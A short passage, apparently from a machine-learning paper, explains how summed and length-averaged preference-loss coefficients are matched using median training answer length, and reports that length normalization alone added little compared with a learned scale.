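With $\beta_{\text{sum}} = 0.05$ and a median answer length of 300 tokens, $\beta_{\text{avg}}$ would be 15. The two losses are then the same for any pair whose answers both have 300 tokens. The rule uses the lengths of the training answers and no test results, so neither loss can gain an advantage from extra tuning.

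In their experiments with margins based on preference strength, length normalization alone added little. The large gain came when they also used their learned scale, but they refitted that scale after normalizing and caution that this comparison does not separate the two effects.
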